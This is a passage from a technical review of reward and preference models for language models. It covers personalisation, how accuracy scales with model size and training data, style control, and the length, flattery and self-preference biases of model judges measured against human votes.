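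A developer usually has a user's earlier posts but no rubric. Adding those posts directly to the input of existing preference models lowered their accuracy. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to infer a likely rubric from the posts. Giving the preference models the inferred rubric restored their accuracy and often raised it above what they had achieved without any user information.

They also trained personalised preference models at two sizes, using five methods. A user profile improved accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons at 8B but only 5 of 15 at 3B. Larger models may make better use of a profile, but some of the 8B models also had more room to improve. With the basic Bradley-Terry method and no profile, the 8B model averaged 59.2% accuracy and the 3B model 70.4%.

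Real users' ratings give less encouraging results for personalisation. Chen and colleagues used the first turn of PRISM conversations to fit weights for features such as length. These weights correctly predicted 54.8% of 17,908 later choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure doesn't measure each person's consistency, because the weights were averages over all participants. The later choices were also between two responses from the same language model, which probably made them harder to predict.

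A separate analysis found that participants differed reliably in how much they rewarded length. The average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If individual weights follow a normal distribution, about 9% of people preferred shorter responses, other things being equal. For most features, however, the weights varied at least as much between conversations as between people, as when someone may want a short answer to one question and a long answer to the next.

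These differences were real but hard to measure for any one person. Participants had a median of six conversations. When Chen and colleagues split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the person's preferences from each half, the two estimates had an average correlation of 0.02. Simulations showed that correlations this low are expected with so few conversations, even when people have stable differences of the estimated size.

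Personal information therefore added very little. A pooled model ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The largest improvement from any kind of personal information was 0.13 percentage points, and adding demographics and experience with language models lowered accuracy by 0.55 points. Replacing the pooled model with a more flexible one that used no information about individuals raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

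Chen and colleagues also cite PRISM-X, a follow-up that recruited 530 of the same participants two years later. There too, fine-tuning on an individual's preferences worked only marginally better than fine-tuning on pooled preferences. Disagreement between people may still limit accuracy, but to get past that limit, a developer would need much more history from each user or a better way of asking what they want.

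### Scores that are still below the ceiling

Disagreement between people can stop a model from improving only once the model is near the ceiling. A better pooled model gained 1.11 points over the simpler PRISM model, so the simpler model hadn't reached the ceiling.

The same is true of the weaker models tested on PPE-Human. After fine-tuning on different preference datasets, the 7B models in the WorldPM study had style-controlled accuracies from 63.2% to 66.8%, and the 72B models from 64.8% to 68.9%. The ceiling must be at least about 69%, apart from sampling error and a small allowance for fitting the style weights, because one model reached that accuracy. A model at 63% could therefore gain about six points or more without any information about individual voters.

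In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found errors that disagreement doesn't easily explain. They trained a small preference model on 25 random subsets of PRISM, then did the same with Community, another set of human preferences. Each pair appeared in 20 of the subsets, so they could compare how well the model predicted a choice when it had been trained on that pair and when it had not.

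PRISM's ratings show how strongly each person preferred one response over another. The trained models predicted strong preferences much better than weak ones on pairs they had seen, but on unseen pairs the strength of the preference made little difference unless it was extreme. A person who rates one response 90 and another 20 is unlikely to be choosing at random, so a model that had learned what people value should predict such choices more accurately than close ones.

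The models relied on shortcuts instead. In PRISM, the best predictor of whether the preference model judged a pair correctly was which language models had written the two responses. The preference model had learned to recognise the style of popular language models, and it often failed when someone preferred a response from a less popular one. Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a larger model from the same family and reached the same conclusions.

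HelpSteer2 is another reason to doubt that disagreement is the whole explanation. NVIDIA's team removed much of the disagreement from that dataset, so its ceiling should be relatively high. If disagreement were the main obstacle, the forum-trained models should have kept improving there for longer, but training on more forum pairs didn't lower their loss there either.

Disagreement between people may hide the benefit of size more than it prevents it. On PPE-Human, the 72B models fine-tuned in the WorldPM study beat the matching 7B models by about two points on average after style control. If Arena voters split 70/30 on a typical pair, each extra point of accuracy means that a model picks the majority's choice 2.5 percentage points more often. A two-point lead would then mean that the larger model picks it about five points more often.

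## Whether the gain comes from parameters or from training data

On Chatbot Arena votes, the WorldPM study's 72B model did better than its 7B model after style control, but training on more forum pairs didn't help at any size. Wang and colleagues don't explain this difference. If the right training pairs help more than extra parameters, a small preference model could judge subjective tasks as well as a much larger one.

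### More pairs from the same forum

Results on the three subjective test sets stopped improving at around 3 million pairs, a fifth of the forum data. In smaller runs, accuracy also barely rose with more data. A 7B model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs agreed with 62.8% of the PPE-Human votes, and one trained on 2 million pairs agreed with 63.1%. Each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points because the test set has about 16,000 votes, so the 0.3-point difference could easily be chance.

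The models' accuracy on held-out forum pairs kept rising, though, so they were getting better at predicting StackExchange voters' preferences but not Arena voters'.

A wider range of topics didn't help either. Training only on StackOverflow, StackExchange's programming section, gave 63.3% on PPE-Human, while training on everything outside programming and mathematics gave 62.7% and oversampling rare programming topics gave 62.4%. But switching from StackExchange to Reddit lowered the score by almost eight points. Wang and colleagues conclude that people on the same forum have similar preferences whatever the topic. If so, the last 12 million pairs may have added little to what the models learned about preferences from the first 3 million.

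### How much overconfidence can explain

Growing overconfidence can raise a preference model's test loss without changing its accuracy. But when the style-control regression refits α, it corrects any uniform widening of the score gaps. Wang and colleagues still found no improvement with more forum pairs after this refitting, so uniform widening can't explain the lack of improvement.

A single α can't fully correct a model that is overconfident on only some prompts. Suppose a model is right on 90% of factual pairs and 60% of pairs that depend on taste, and a test has equal numbers of both. The model gives every pair a gap of 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence. That confidence is right for the factual pairs but too high for the taste pairs, and the average loss is 0.65. The best single α is 0.5, which lowers confidence to 75% on every pair and the loss to 0.56. A separate α for each kind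 of pair would lower the loss to 0.50.

Some of the rise in subjective loss could come from this kind of uneven overconfidence. But overconfidence doesn't explain why accuracy barely changed between 800,000 and 2 million pairs.

The label ceiling doesn't explain the plateau well either, because the forum-trained model stopped improving well below that ceiling. The same 7B base model reached 65.5% on PPE-Human without style control when trained on the RLHFlow dataset, which Wang and colleagues put at about 800,000 pairs. That is 2.7 points higher than when it was trained on 800,000 forum pairs.

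The most likely explanation is that StackExchange users and Arena visitors want different things from an answer, so training on more StackExchange votes would only reinforce StackExchange users' preferences.

### Fine-tuning at two sizes

Wang and colleagues also compared the effects of size and data by fine-tuning 7B and 72B models on three preference datasets. HelpSteer2 has about 7,000 pairs labelled using its helpfulness ratings, UltraFeedback has about 100,000 pairs labelled by a language model, and RLHFlow is the largest. For each dataset, they started once from the ordinary Qwen2.5 model and once from the version already trained on forum votes. They trained for at least two passes through each dataset and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs from the same dataset.

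These are the resulting accuracies on PPE-Human, with the leads calculated before rounding:

| Fine-tuning data | Forum training first | 7B and 72B with style control (%) | 72B lead | 7B and 72B without style control (%) | 72B lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | No | 63.3, 64.8 | 1.4 | 62.1, 62.2 | 0.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | Yes | 64.9, 66.7 | 1.8 | 63.8, 65.5 | 1.7 |
| UltraFeedback | No | 63.2, 65.1 | 1.9 | 60.9, 62.1 | 1.2 |
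| UltraFeedback | Yes | 63.9, 66.9 | 3.1 | 61.6, 64.5 | 2.9 |
| RLHFlow | No | 66.2, 68.1 | 2.0 | 65.5, 67.6 | 2.1 |
| RLHFlow | Yes | 66.8, 68.9 | 2.2 | 66.0, 68.3 | 2.3 |

The 72B model leads in every row, by an average of 2.0 points with style control and 1.7 without it. This is better evidence for an effect of size than the forum-trained comparison alone, because each row required two new fine-tuning runs. But the rows aren't fully independent, because all the runs start from the same two base models.

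Style control adds only 0.3 points to the larger models' average lead. Most of that increase comes from the two rows for models fine-tuned on HelpSteer2 or UltraFeedback without forum training. In the other four rows, style control changes the lead by about 0.2 points or less, so most of the benefit of size is visible in the raw scores.

Style control, which fits a few weights to the voters' style preferences, raised the 7B UltraFeedback model's accuracy from 60.9% to 63.2%. The 72B model scored 62.1% without it, so style control improved accuracy more than a tenfold increase in parameters did. On RLHFlow, size added more (2.1 points) than style control (0.6 points).

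Training data also mattered more than model size in some comparisons. Among models without forum training, the 7B model trained on RLHFlow beat the 72B models trained on HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback after style control. It isn't clear that RLHFlow's larger number of pairs explains this result. UltraFeedback has about 14 times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, but switching from HelpSteer2 to UltraFeedback lowered the 7B score by 0.1 points and raised the 72B score by 0.4. The three datasets also differ in prompts and labelling, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of quantity.

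Forum training raised PPE-Human accuracy in all six comparisons, by 0.6 to 1.9 points after style control. The models had therefore learned something relevant to Arena votes from the forum pairs, even though further forum training had stopped improving their direct scores. Fine-tuning may have preserved what was useful while replacing the forum's preferences with ones closer to those of Arena voters. The gains were smallest with RLHFlow, as expected if a large fine-tuning dataset already covers much of the same material.

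Forum training improved the 72B model by an average of 1.5 points and the 7B model by 1.0. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of the 72B model that had been trained on 5, 10 or 15 million forum pairs. Accuracy on objective tasks improved most consistently with more forum training, while results on subjective tasks fluctuated.

### How much of the lead is knowledge

Size made a much larger difference on pairs from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects, than on PPE-Human. With style control and no forum training, the 72B model led on MMLU-Pro by 6.7 points after fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, 6.8 after UltraFeedback and 11.1 after RLHFlow. The corresponding leads on PPE-Human were 1.4 to 2.0 points.

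Disagreement among Arena voters makes the lead on PPE-Human look smaller than it is, but even an underlying lead of about five points would be smaller than the lead on MMLU-Pro.

Size helps less on other objective tests. On pairs from the mathematics benchmark MATH, the 72B model trailed by 1.1 points after training on HelpSteer2 and led by 1.0 after UltraFeedback and 0.4 after RLHFlow. The MMLU-Pro result shows that size helps a lot when the answer depends on academic knowledge, but it doesn't show that size always helps more on objective tests than on subjective ones.

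Factual knowledge could also account for the larger model's whole lead on PPE-Human. If a quarter of the votes depended on whether an answer was factually right, and the larger model were eight points more accurate on those pairs, it would lead by two points overall even if it were no better at judging tone or writing quality. Wang and colleagues don't report PPE-Human accuracy separately for pairs without factual errors, so their results can't rule this out.

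### Size comparisons in other families

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present a much larger set of small models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and selected 26 million of them using human checking, judgements by language models and automatic filters. They then trained scalar preference models of several sizes on this selection, with the same learning rate and batch size.

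The table gives their results on PPE-Human and PPE's objective pairs, along with scores they list for two other families. J1 is a generative preference model, and InternLM2-Reward is a scalar model trained on 2.4 million private pairs. None of these scores are style-controlled.

| Family | Parameters | PPE-Human accuracy (%) | PPE objective accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 on Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B | 65.3, 67.6, 69.5, 70.6 | 68.3, 70.5, 74.7, 75.1 |
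| Skywork-V2 on Llama 3 | 1B, 3B, 8B | 66.6, 69.1, 77.3 | 67.4, 72.1, 83.4 |
| Skywork-V2 data on Gemma 2 | 2B, 9B | 67.9, 76.9 | 71.2, 82.0 |
| Skywork-V2 data on Gemma 3 | 1B, 4B | 70.1, 68.9 | 73.8, 73.7 |
| InternLM2-Reward | 1.8B, 7B, 20B | 57.3, 62.1, 61.0 | 53.6, 60.0, 63.0 |
| J1 on Llama | 8B, 70B | 60.3, 66.3 | 59.2, 72.9 |

The Qwen3 row is the clearest evidence that size can help on human votes. Accuracy rises with each step up through the four sizes, by about 1.5 points per doubling up to 4B and 1.1 points from 4B to 8B. The total gain of 5.3 points is close to the 6.8-point gain on objective pairs. In WorldPM's fine-tuning experiment, the gain from 7B to 72B is only about 0.6 points per doubling, so the benefit may shrink as models get larger, although the training data also differ.

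This trend with model size appears without style control, whereas the forum-trained 7B and 72B models had similar results until Wang and colleagues controlled for style. A difference between raters could also explain this contrast. If the Skywork training labels favour much the same style as Arena voters, a larger model can learn that preference along with everything else, and style would not mask the gain from size.

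The other rows show a less consistent trend. InternLM2-Reward improves from 1.8B to 7B and then declines at 20B, much as it did on Personalized RewardBench. The Gemma 3 models get slightly worse with size. The Gemma results need some caution because Liu and colleagues report them in a separate table that is inconsistent with their main one. The same public 2B model scores 59.7% on PPE-Human in one table and 55.4% in the other.

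The choice of base model can matter as much as its size. At 8B, with identical training data, the Llama version scores 77.3% and the Qwen3 version 70.6%. That gap is larger than the improvement from 0.6B to 8B within Qwen3. Llama's gain of 8.2 points between 3B and 8B may partly reflect a change of base model, because the two smaller models come from Llama 3.2 and the 8B model from Llama 3.1.

Scores this high would also raise the minimum estimate of PPE-Human's label ceiling from the 69% implied by the best WorldPM model to about 80%. A version of the 8B Llama model trained on additional pairs, whose labels were reversed because the filters judged them wrong, reached 79.8%. This assumes that no test pairs leaked into training. Liu and colleagues removed training pairs that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter check later found no further contamination.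 A leak from PPE-Human also wouldn't explain their results on a private set of human judgements, where agreement was 71.0% for the 1.7B Qwen3 model, 75.6% for the 4B and 81.2% for the 8B Llama.

RM-Bench tests the effect of style more directly. From the 0.6B to the 8B Qwen3 model, accuracy rose only from 90.3% to 91.9% when the correct answer had the richer style, but from 54.8% to 70.1% when the incorrect answer did. When the styles matched, it rose from 78.0% to 85.7%. The larger model was therefore better at finding errors in general, but it improved most when the incorrect answer had the richer style, which supports the idea that larger models rely less on style when the training data are held fixed. These results don't show that larger models judge subjective tasks better, because one of the answers is always wrong.

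RewardBench 2 also includes preference models trained on Llama 3.1 at different sizes, and Liu and colleagues cite it for the claim that 70B models bring larger gains. Its test categories include factuality, mathematics, safety and precise instruction-following. A larger model could score higher overall entirely because it detects errors better, so the total is weak evidence of how well it predicts votes on a cover letter or a poem.

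The probing tests by Huo and colleagues add little evidence. RM-Gemma-2B and RM-Mistral-7B, two preference models from the same developer, averaged 74.4% and 76.2% on the easier version. All of the increase came from recognising harmful responses, where accuracy rose from 54.5% to 67.3%. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on helpfulness and didn't change on correctness. Several unrelated models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that the classifiers may have just chosen the most common label, in which case the test couldn't detect an effect of size.

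### When the model sees a reference answer

Results for the 7B model POLAR seem to show that size hardly matters. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* reports that POLAR beats the 72B WorldPM model by an average of 5.8 points on preference tests. On creative writing, POLAR's accuracy is 85.5%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier preference model in the comparison.

POLAR, however, scores how closely a response resembles a reference answer, whereas a normal preference model is given only the prompt and the response. The first stage of training needs no human preferences. POLAR is given two responses from one language model and a third from another, and it learns to score the pair from the same model higher. For the second stage, people rank three responses to each prompt. The best response serves as the reference, and POLAR learns to score the second-best above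 the worst.

POLAR receives a reference answer that shows what the grader considers good. If the reference poem is short and unrhymed, POLAR can favour the response with those qualities, while the WorldPM model has no example of what the grader likes. POLAR's advantage may therefore come from the extra input as much as from its training. A fair test of model size would give both models the same reference.

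### Which raters supplied the pairs

Liu and colleagues also trained a separate preference model on each of 39 public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena itself scored highest on PPE-Human, at 69.4%. Training on 55,000 Arena votes gave 67.1%, training on HelpSteer2 gave 61.5%, and training on all the datasets combined gave 65.5%.

Adding millions of pairs from other sources to the Arena votes thus made the model worse at predicting what Arena voters prefer. One would expect this if who the raters are matters more than how many pairs there are. It may also explain why forum data stopped helping in the WorldPM study.

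The model trained on 100,000 Arena votes led on PPE-Human but scored only 58.4% on RM-Bench, compared with 70.2% for the model trained on everything. It may have learned the voters' taste for length and formatting along with their judgement of content, and a style-controlled score would show how much of its lead on PPE-Human depends on style. The training and test votes may also overlap, since both come from the same website. Liu and colleagues describe their checks for contamination in the main dataset but don't say whether they applied them here.

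The care taken in labelling matters as well as the source of the labels. In another experiment, the same annotators labelled three comparable sets of response pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the preference model's average benchmark score by 0.4 points. When they also had a description of what the user probably wanted and guidelines for that pair, the score rose by 1.1 points. When they could also check claims with search engines and language models, the score rose by 3.2 points.

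In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs failed to improve on the model trained on the small starting set, while adding checked pairs kept raising the score. Liu and colleagues note that this partly agrees with the WorldPM finding on subjective tests. But their score averages several benchmarks, most of them about correctness or safety, where checking facts would naturally help, so the result isn't direct evidence that better labels improve judgements of taste.

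These comparisons suggest that data and parameters both contribute, but the source of the data can matter more. On PPE-Human, the 0.6B Skywork model scored 65.3%, slightly above two older 70B preference models at 64.2%. When models were trained on the same dataset, however, the larger one usually did better.

### An experiment that would separate the two

The WorldPM study varied model size and training-set size together, and accuracy rose with both on held-out forum pairs, where the training and test raters matched. But most StackExchange content concerns programming and mathematics, and none of these studies made the same comparison with chatbot users' votes for both training and testing. Researchers could do this with four or five models from one family and nested sets of Arena votes, such as 12,500, 25,000, 50,000 and 100,000 pairs. They would need to choose a suitable learning rate for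 each size and keep all test prompts out of training. With N parameters and D training pairs, they could then fit the test loss to

loss = E + A × N^(−a) + B × D^(−b).

The N term shrinks as the model grows, and the D term shrinks as the training set grows. E is the loss that remains when both are very large. If E is most of the loss at moderate sizes, disagreement between voters is the main limit. If the D term is still large at 100,000 pairs, collecting more votes from the same population should help. The formula can't describe a loss that rises with more data, as the WorldPM losses sometimes did. A rise in this experiment would therefore show that a difference between raters isn't the whole explanation.

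The test set should have several votes on each pair, so that researchers can estimate disagreement among voters directly and compare it with E. They should report results with and without style control, along with the fitted style weights that the WorldPM paper leaves out.

Experts should check a separate group of test pairs to confirm that neither response contains factual errors or fails to follow instructions. If the larger models lose their lead on these pairs, that lead probably came from knowledge. If they keep it after style control, they are better at judging something else that voters care about.

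Each combination of model size and training data also needs repeated training runs. If retraining the same model typically changes its accuracy by 0.5 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Four runs of each model would halve that to 0.35. This is small enough to measure a two-point lead reasonably well and to detect a change of a point or more in that lead as the training set grows.

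## Why the gain is weaker when the labels come from other models

After style control, the forum-trained 72B model predicted Chatbot Arena votes better than the 7B model, but it still did slightly worse on RMB-Helpful, whose labels came from GPT-4 Turbo. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's labels may reflect other preferences that the regression doesn't adjust for, but they don't say which. The difference is small and based on one training run at each size, so it could also be due to chance.

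A hidden preference in GPT-4 can explain the exception only if the two preference models share it to different degrees. If both ignore it equally, both will be marked wrong on about the same number of pairs. Several studies show that model judges have preferences beyond length and formatting, but they provide much less evidence on whether larger preference models share those preferences less than smaller ones do.

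### Apparent thoroughness and tone

The scoring method behind RMB-Helpful favours broad coverage. GPT-4 listed up to five features of a good response, then scored each response mainly by how many it had. A response with no features scored 1, one or two features scored 2, and all five scored 5, with half points allowed. For a question about sleep, the features might be a regular schedule, screens, room temperature, caffeine and when to see a doctor. A response with one sentence on each could score 5, while an equally long response that explains two of them well could score 2.

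Zhou and colleagues included conciseness among the qualities GPT-4 should consider when choosing features, so the method doesn't simply reward padding. But style control doesn't adjust for the number of points covered, so a larger model that favours a focused answer would still be marked wrong when GPT-4's label favours one that covers more points.

Other model judges also favour breadth over detail. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on pairs in which one response made specific claims and the other covered many things vaguely. One vague response claimed that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", while the specific one explained that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers the risk of diabetes. The judges disagreed most with the human majority on vagueness and length.

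The model judges also chose flattering responses about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The scalar preference models in the same study chose flattering responses about as often as people did, though not always on the same pairs. A scalar model's preferences on tone can therefore be closer to people's than to a model judge's. These averages don't separate the scalar models by size.

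Citations can also make an answer look thorough. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people and model judges both prefer answers with more diverse citations, and that the models' preference is stronger. The model judges couldn't look up the cited works, so they were responding to how well researched an answer looked.

Style control may not fully remove even the preference for length. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) compared twelve model judges with human annotators on 2,205 pairs in seven languages. When asked which response was better overall, judges and people chose the longer one about equally often if the lengths differed by less than 25%. If one response was at least twice as long, the judges chose it 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. A regression with one linear term for length can't fully reproduce a preference that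 appears only at large gaps.

Judges also differ in how they respond to length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on answers padded with filler. On a scale where 0 means no preference and positive scores favour the padded answer, Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. When the longer answer was more complete, all five judges chose it at least 88% of the time. If GPT-4 Turbo is like GPT-4o here, its labels may favour completeness more than length itself. The regression can correct for completeness only to the extent that it correlates with length.

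### Text from related models

A judge may favour answers written by itself or a related model. This bias is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may really be better, so *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answers with a separate "gold" judgement of their quality.

Mikhailov and colleagues measured each judge's preferences against those of human annotators and unrelated judges. In nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related model, the judge favoured the related model's answers by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points. GPT-5's preference for GPT-4's answers was the largest. But GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, so being in the same family doesn't reliably predict whether a judge will favour or disfavour a model's answers.

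Other measurements are just as mixed. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge gave smaller Gemma models a win rate 3.8 points higher than other judges did. A Llama judge gave its own family a win rate 2.6 points higher, while a Qwen judge gave its own family one 2.8 points lower. *UDA* (2025) reports a range from −38% to +90% when judges rated their own answers to Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts.

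Family preference probably explains little of the RMB-Helpful result. Twelve language models wrote the responses, and only GPT-4o-mini came from OpenAI, which also developed the labeller. If all pairings of these models were equally common, GPT-4o-mini would appear in one pair in six, and an 11-point preference on those pairs would change fewer than 2% of all labels. GPT-4o, also from OpenAI, matched 81.5% of the labels, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched 83.8%.

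*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work that links self-preference to how probable the judge finds a text. A judge may therefore favour any answer that resembles what it would have written, even one from outside its own model family.

Model judges from different developers seem to have similar preferences. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE came from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.46 with each other and 0.28 with people. The gap was wider for naturalness, at 0.47 against 0.24. Judges from the same family agreed barely more than judges from different families.

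Part of this gap comes from noise in the human labels. Each pair had one annotator, whose mistakes would lower agreement with every judge without lowering the judges' agreement with each other. Ties also contribute. All five judges rejected the human label on 8.9% of comparisons, and in 57% of those cases they chose a winner where the annotator had marked a tie. RMB-Helpful has no ties, and it labels one response "better" even if GPT-4's scores differ by only half a point. Some of its labels may therefore reflect a distinction that most people wouldn't draw.

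### Order effects and the wording of instructions

Some judges favour whichever response comes first. In PRIMEAPE, Qwen2.5-7B chose the first response in both orders on 45.7% of comparisons, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did so on 2.2%. This bias can't explain the exception on RMB-Helpful, because GPT-4 scored each response separately.

The judge's instructions had more influence on those labels. Zhou and colleagues compared their method with simply asking GPT-4 for a score, on pairs where three human annotators had agreed. GPT-4 matched the annotators on 84.7% of pairs when it listed the features first and 76.0% when it only gave a score. With a simpler prompt, the same model would therefore have produced noticeably different labels.

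Small changes of wording usually matter less. Mikhailov and colleagues tried three prompts, and the one they selected was within 1.1 points of the best in every language, averaged over the criteria. But the same judge ranked first under all three prompts in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion.

Asking a judge to reason before deciding may change its verdicts more than asking it to disregard length. In the citation study, every judge kept at least 97% of its verdicts when asked to disregard length, but that minimum fell to 84% with chain-of-thought reasoning.

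### The best of 256 answers under two judges

Wang and colleagues also tested their forum-trained models by having them select answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote 256 answers to each prompt in AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Versions of the 7B and 72B preference models saved at different points in training each picked the answer they scored highest. A language model then graded the selected answers using each benchmark's own instructions.

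| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the judge | Write an answer first, correct any mistakes in the two responses, then consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise | Choose the best output "from a human perspective", with a short explanation |
| 72B against 7B without style control | 72B clearly better | Hard to distinguish |
| 72B against 7B with style control | 72B clearly better | 72B better |
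| Forum pairs used at the best result | About 10 million | 0.6 million for the 72B model |

As training continued, the preference models picked shorter answers on both benchmarks, and the 72B model picked shorter answers than the 7B model. This didn't lower scores on Arena-Hard, whose judge is explicitly instructed to value concision. AlpacaEval's uncorrected scores were higher for longer answers, so the larger model's advantage showed only in the length-controlled version.

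The 72B model peaked on AlpacaEval after only 4% of the forum data. Later training may have moved it away from the detailed answers that AlpacaEval's judge rates highly. If so, the same preference model would appear fully trained on one benchmark while still improving on the other.

Both preference models chose from answers by the same language model, so a judge's bias toward a particular model family couldn't easily favour the 72B model over the 7B model. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of which qualities in an answer affect the judge's decisions. The 72B model did better under both judges once length was controlled, so the larger preference model doesn't always do worse than the smaller one when the labels come from a language model.

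Concision is only one possible explanation for the difference between the benchmarks. Arena-Hard's judge also writes its own answer and looks for errors, which could help a 72B model that is better at avoiding wrong answers. The two benchmarks also use different prompts. Having one judge evaluate the same selected answers under each benchmark's judging instructions would show how much of the difference depends on the wording of those instructions.

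### Fine-tuned models on GPT-4's labels

The exception disappears when Wang and colleagues fine-tune the models on ordinary preference data. These are the accuracies on RMB-Helpful, with the leads calculated before rounding:

| Fine-tuning data | Forum training first | 7B and 72B with style control (%) | 72B lead | 7B and 72B without style control (%) | 72B lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | No | 74.3, 77.8 | 3.4 | 72.5, 76.4 | 3.9 |
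| HelpSteer2 | Yes | 77.0, 78.5 | 1.5 | 75.8, 77.5 | 1.6 |
| UltraFeedback | No | 78.4, 79.8 | 1.4 | 75.6, 75.6 | 0.0 |
| UltraFeedback | Yes | 78.8, 81.7 | 2.9 | 75.7, 79.1 | 3.4 |
| RLHFlow | No | 78.7, 79.3 | 0.6 | 77.6, 78.1 | 0.5 |
| RLHFlow | Yes | 79.3, 80.9 | 1.6 | 78.3, 80.1 | 1.8 |

With style control, the 72B model leads in all six settings, by an average of 1.9 points. Its average lead on human votes in PPE-Human was 2.0 points, so after fine-tuning, size helps about as much with model labels as with human votes. The smallest lead, 0.6 points, could be chance. RMB-Helpful has about 10,000 pairs, which would give each score a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points, but the error is somewhat larger because several pairs share a prompt.

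The second row is the most informative about the exception. Both models had already trained on the forum votes, and training on about 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs was enough to put the 72B model 1.5 points ahead. The HelpSteer2 ratings came from people, so the larger model didn't need examples of GPT-4's judgements to catch up. It had probably learned to recognise many of the qualities GPT-4 favours, but had learned from the forum votes to give them too little weight.

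Style control made little difference to most of these leads. The exception is UltraFeedback without forum training, where a tie became a lead of 1.4 points. The fine-tuning results therefore don't suggest that a preference for length in model labels generally obscures the benefit of model size.

Results for other models vary. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 3.1, used as a zero-shot judge, matched 67.5% of GPT-4's helpfulness labels at 8B and 81.1% at 70B. Agreement for InternLM2, a scalar model, fell from 78.2% at 7B to 76.3% at 20B. But the 20B version also did slightly worse than the 7B version on PPE-Human, so the decline isn't specific to GPT-4's labels.

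### Agreement with GPT-4 and agreement with people

The same fine-tuning results show that a preference model can come to agree more with a model judge without agreeing more with people. UltraFeedback's labels come from a language model that rated responses on a five-point scale, much as GPT-4 did for RMB. With style control, switching the fine-tuning data from HelpSteer2 to UltraFeedback raised accuracy on RMB-Helpful by 1.8 to 4.0 points, while accuracy on PPE-Human changed by between −1.1 and +0.4 points.

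UltraFeedback is also much larger than HelpSteer2, but extra data alone should have helped with human votes too. Which model does best also depends on the test set. With forum training, the 72B model did best on RMB-Helpful when fine-tuned on UltraFeedback, but best on PPE-Human when fine-tuned on RLHFlow.

Zhou and colleagues' check of 200 pairs gives a rough idea of how often GPT-4's label goes against most people. Two annotators agreed on helpfulness 70% of the time, which implies a split of about 82 to 18 if every pair divided people in the same proportions. Annotators matched GPT-4 on 75.4% of pairs. If that figure compares GPT-4 with individual annotators, its label would have to match the more popular response on about 90% of pairs. The estimate falls to about 81% if the comparison is with the majority of three annotators.

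By this estimate, 10% to 20% of the labels favour the response that most people would reject. The true share may be higher, because the annotators also saw GPT-4's list of features, which could have biased them towards GPT-4's choices.

Call the share of these disputed pairs d. Let a be how often a preference model sides with people on the undisputed pairs, and b how often it sides with people on the disputed ones. Then

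agreement with people = (1 − d)a + db,

agreement with GPT-4 = (1 − d)a + d(1 − b).

As a hypothetical example, people and GPT-4 disagree on 20% of pairs (d = 20%). A small model matches people's choices on 80% of the pairs where people and GPT-4 agree (a = 80%) and on 50% of the pairs where they disagree (b = 50%). Across all pairs, its agreement is 74% with people and 74% with GPT-4. If a larger model raises a to 82% and b to 60%, agreement with people rises to 77.6%, while agreement with GPT-4 falls to 73.6%. The larger model predicts people's preferences better on both kinds of pair, yet it scores slightly lower on GPT-4's labels, as in the WorldPM study.

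Most of the fine-tuned models already match GPT-4's labels more often than Zhou and colleagues' annotators did. Further gains on RMB-Helpful could come from learning preferences specific to GPT-4. In that case, the score would become a worse guide to human preferences as it rose.

A judge's explanations won't reliably reveal where its tastes differ from people's. Mikhailov and colleagues asked readers to infer the preferred response from a judge's explanation alone. When the judge disagreed with the human label, readers inferred the judge's choice from 87% of explanations and the human choice from 2%. The explanations consistently supported the judge's verdicts, including those that people rejected.

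### Labelling the same pairs twice

To find out why the 72B model fell behind, researchers would need labels from both people and GPT-4 on the same pairs. They would then compare model sizes on the pairs where the labels differ. Several people should judge each pair, because one person's careless choice would look like a real disagreement with GPT-4. Researchers could do this with RMB-Helpful by collecting new human votes, without showing the voters GPT-4's list of features.

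If the 72B model agrees with people more often than the 7B model does on the disputed pairs, the exception comes from the labels. If it does worse on the undisputed pairs, where people and GPT-4 prefer the same response, it really is the weaker judge on that test. Measuring flattery, vagueness and the number of points covered in the disputed pairs would then help identify which of GPT-4's preferences caused the exception.

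If 15% of 10,000 pairs were disputed, there would be 1,500 disputed pairs. If the two preference models chose differently on about 30% of these, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, small enough to detect a five-point gap.

PRIMEAPE already has both human and model verdicts on each pair, but it's too small for this purpose. Its five best judges all disagreed with the human label for overall quality on 12.8% of comparisons, or roughly 280 pairs. If ties are as common among these pairs as in the other unanimous disagreements, the annotator preferred one response in only about 120 of them, and the standard error would be around five points.

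## Whether larger preference models train better writers

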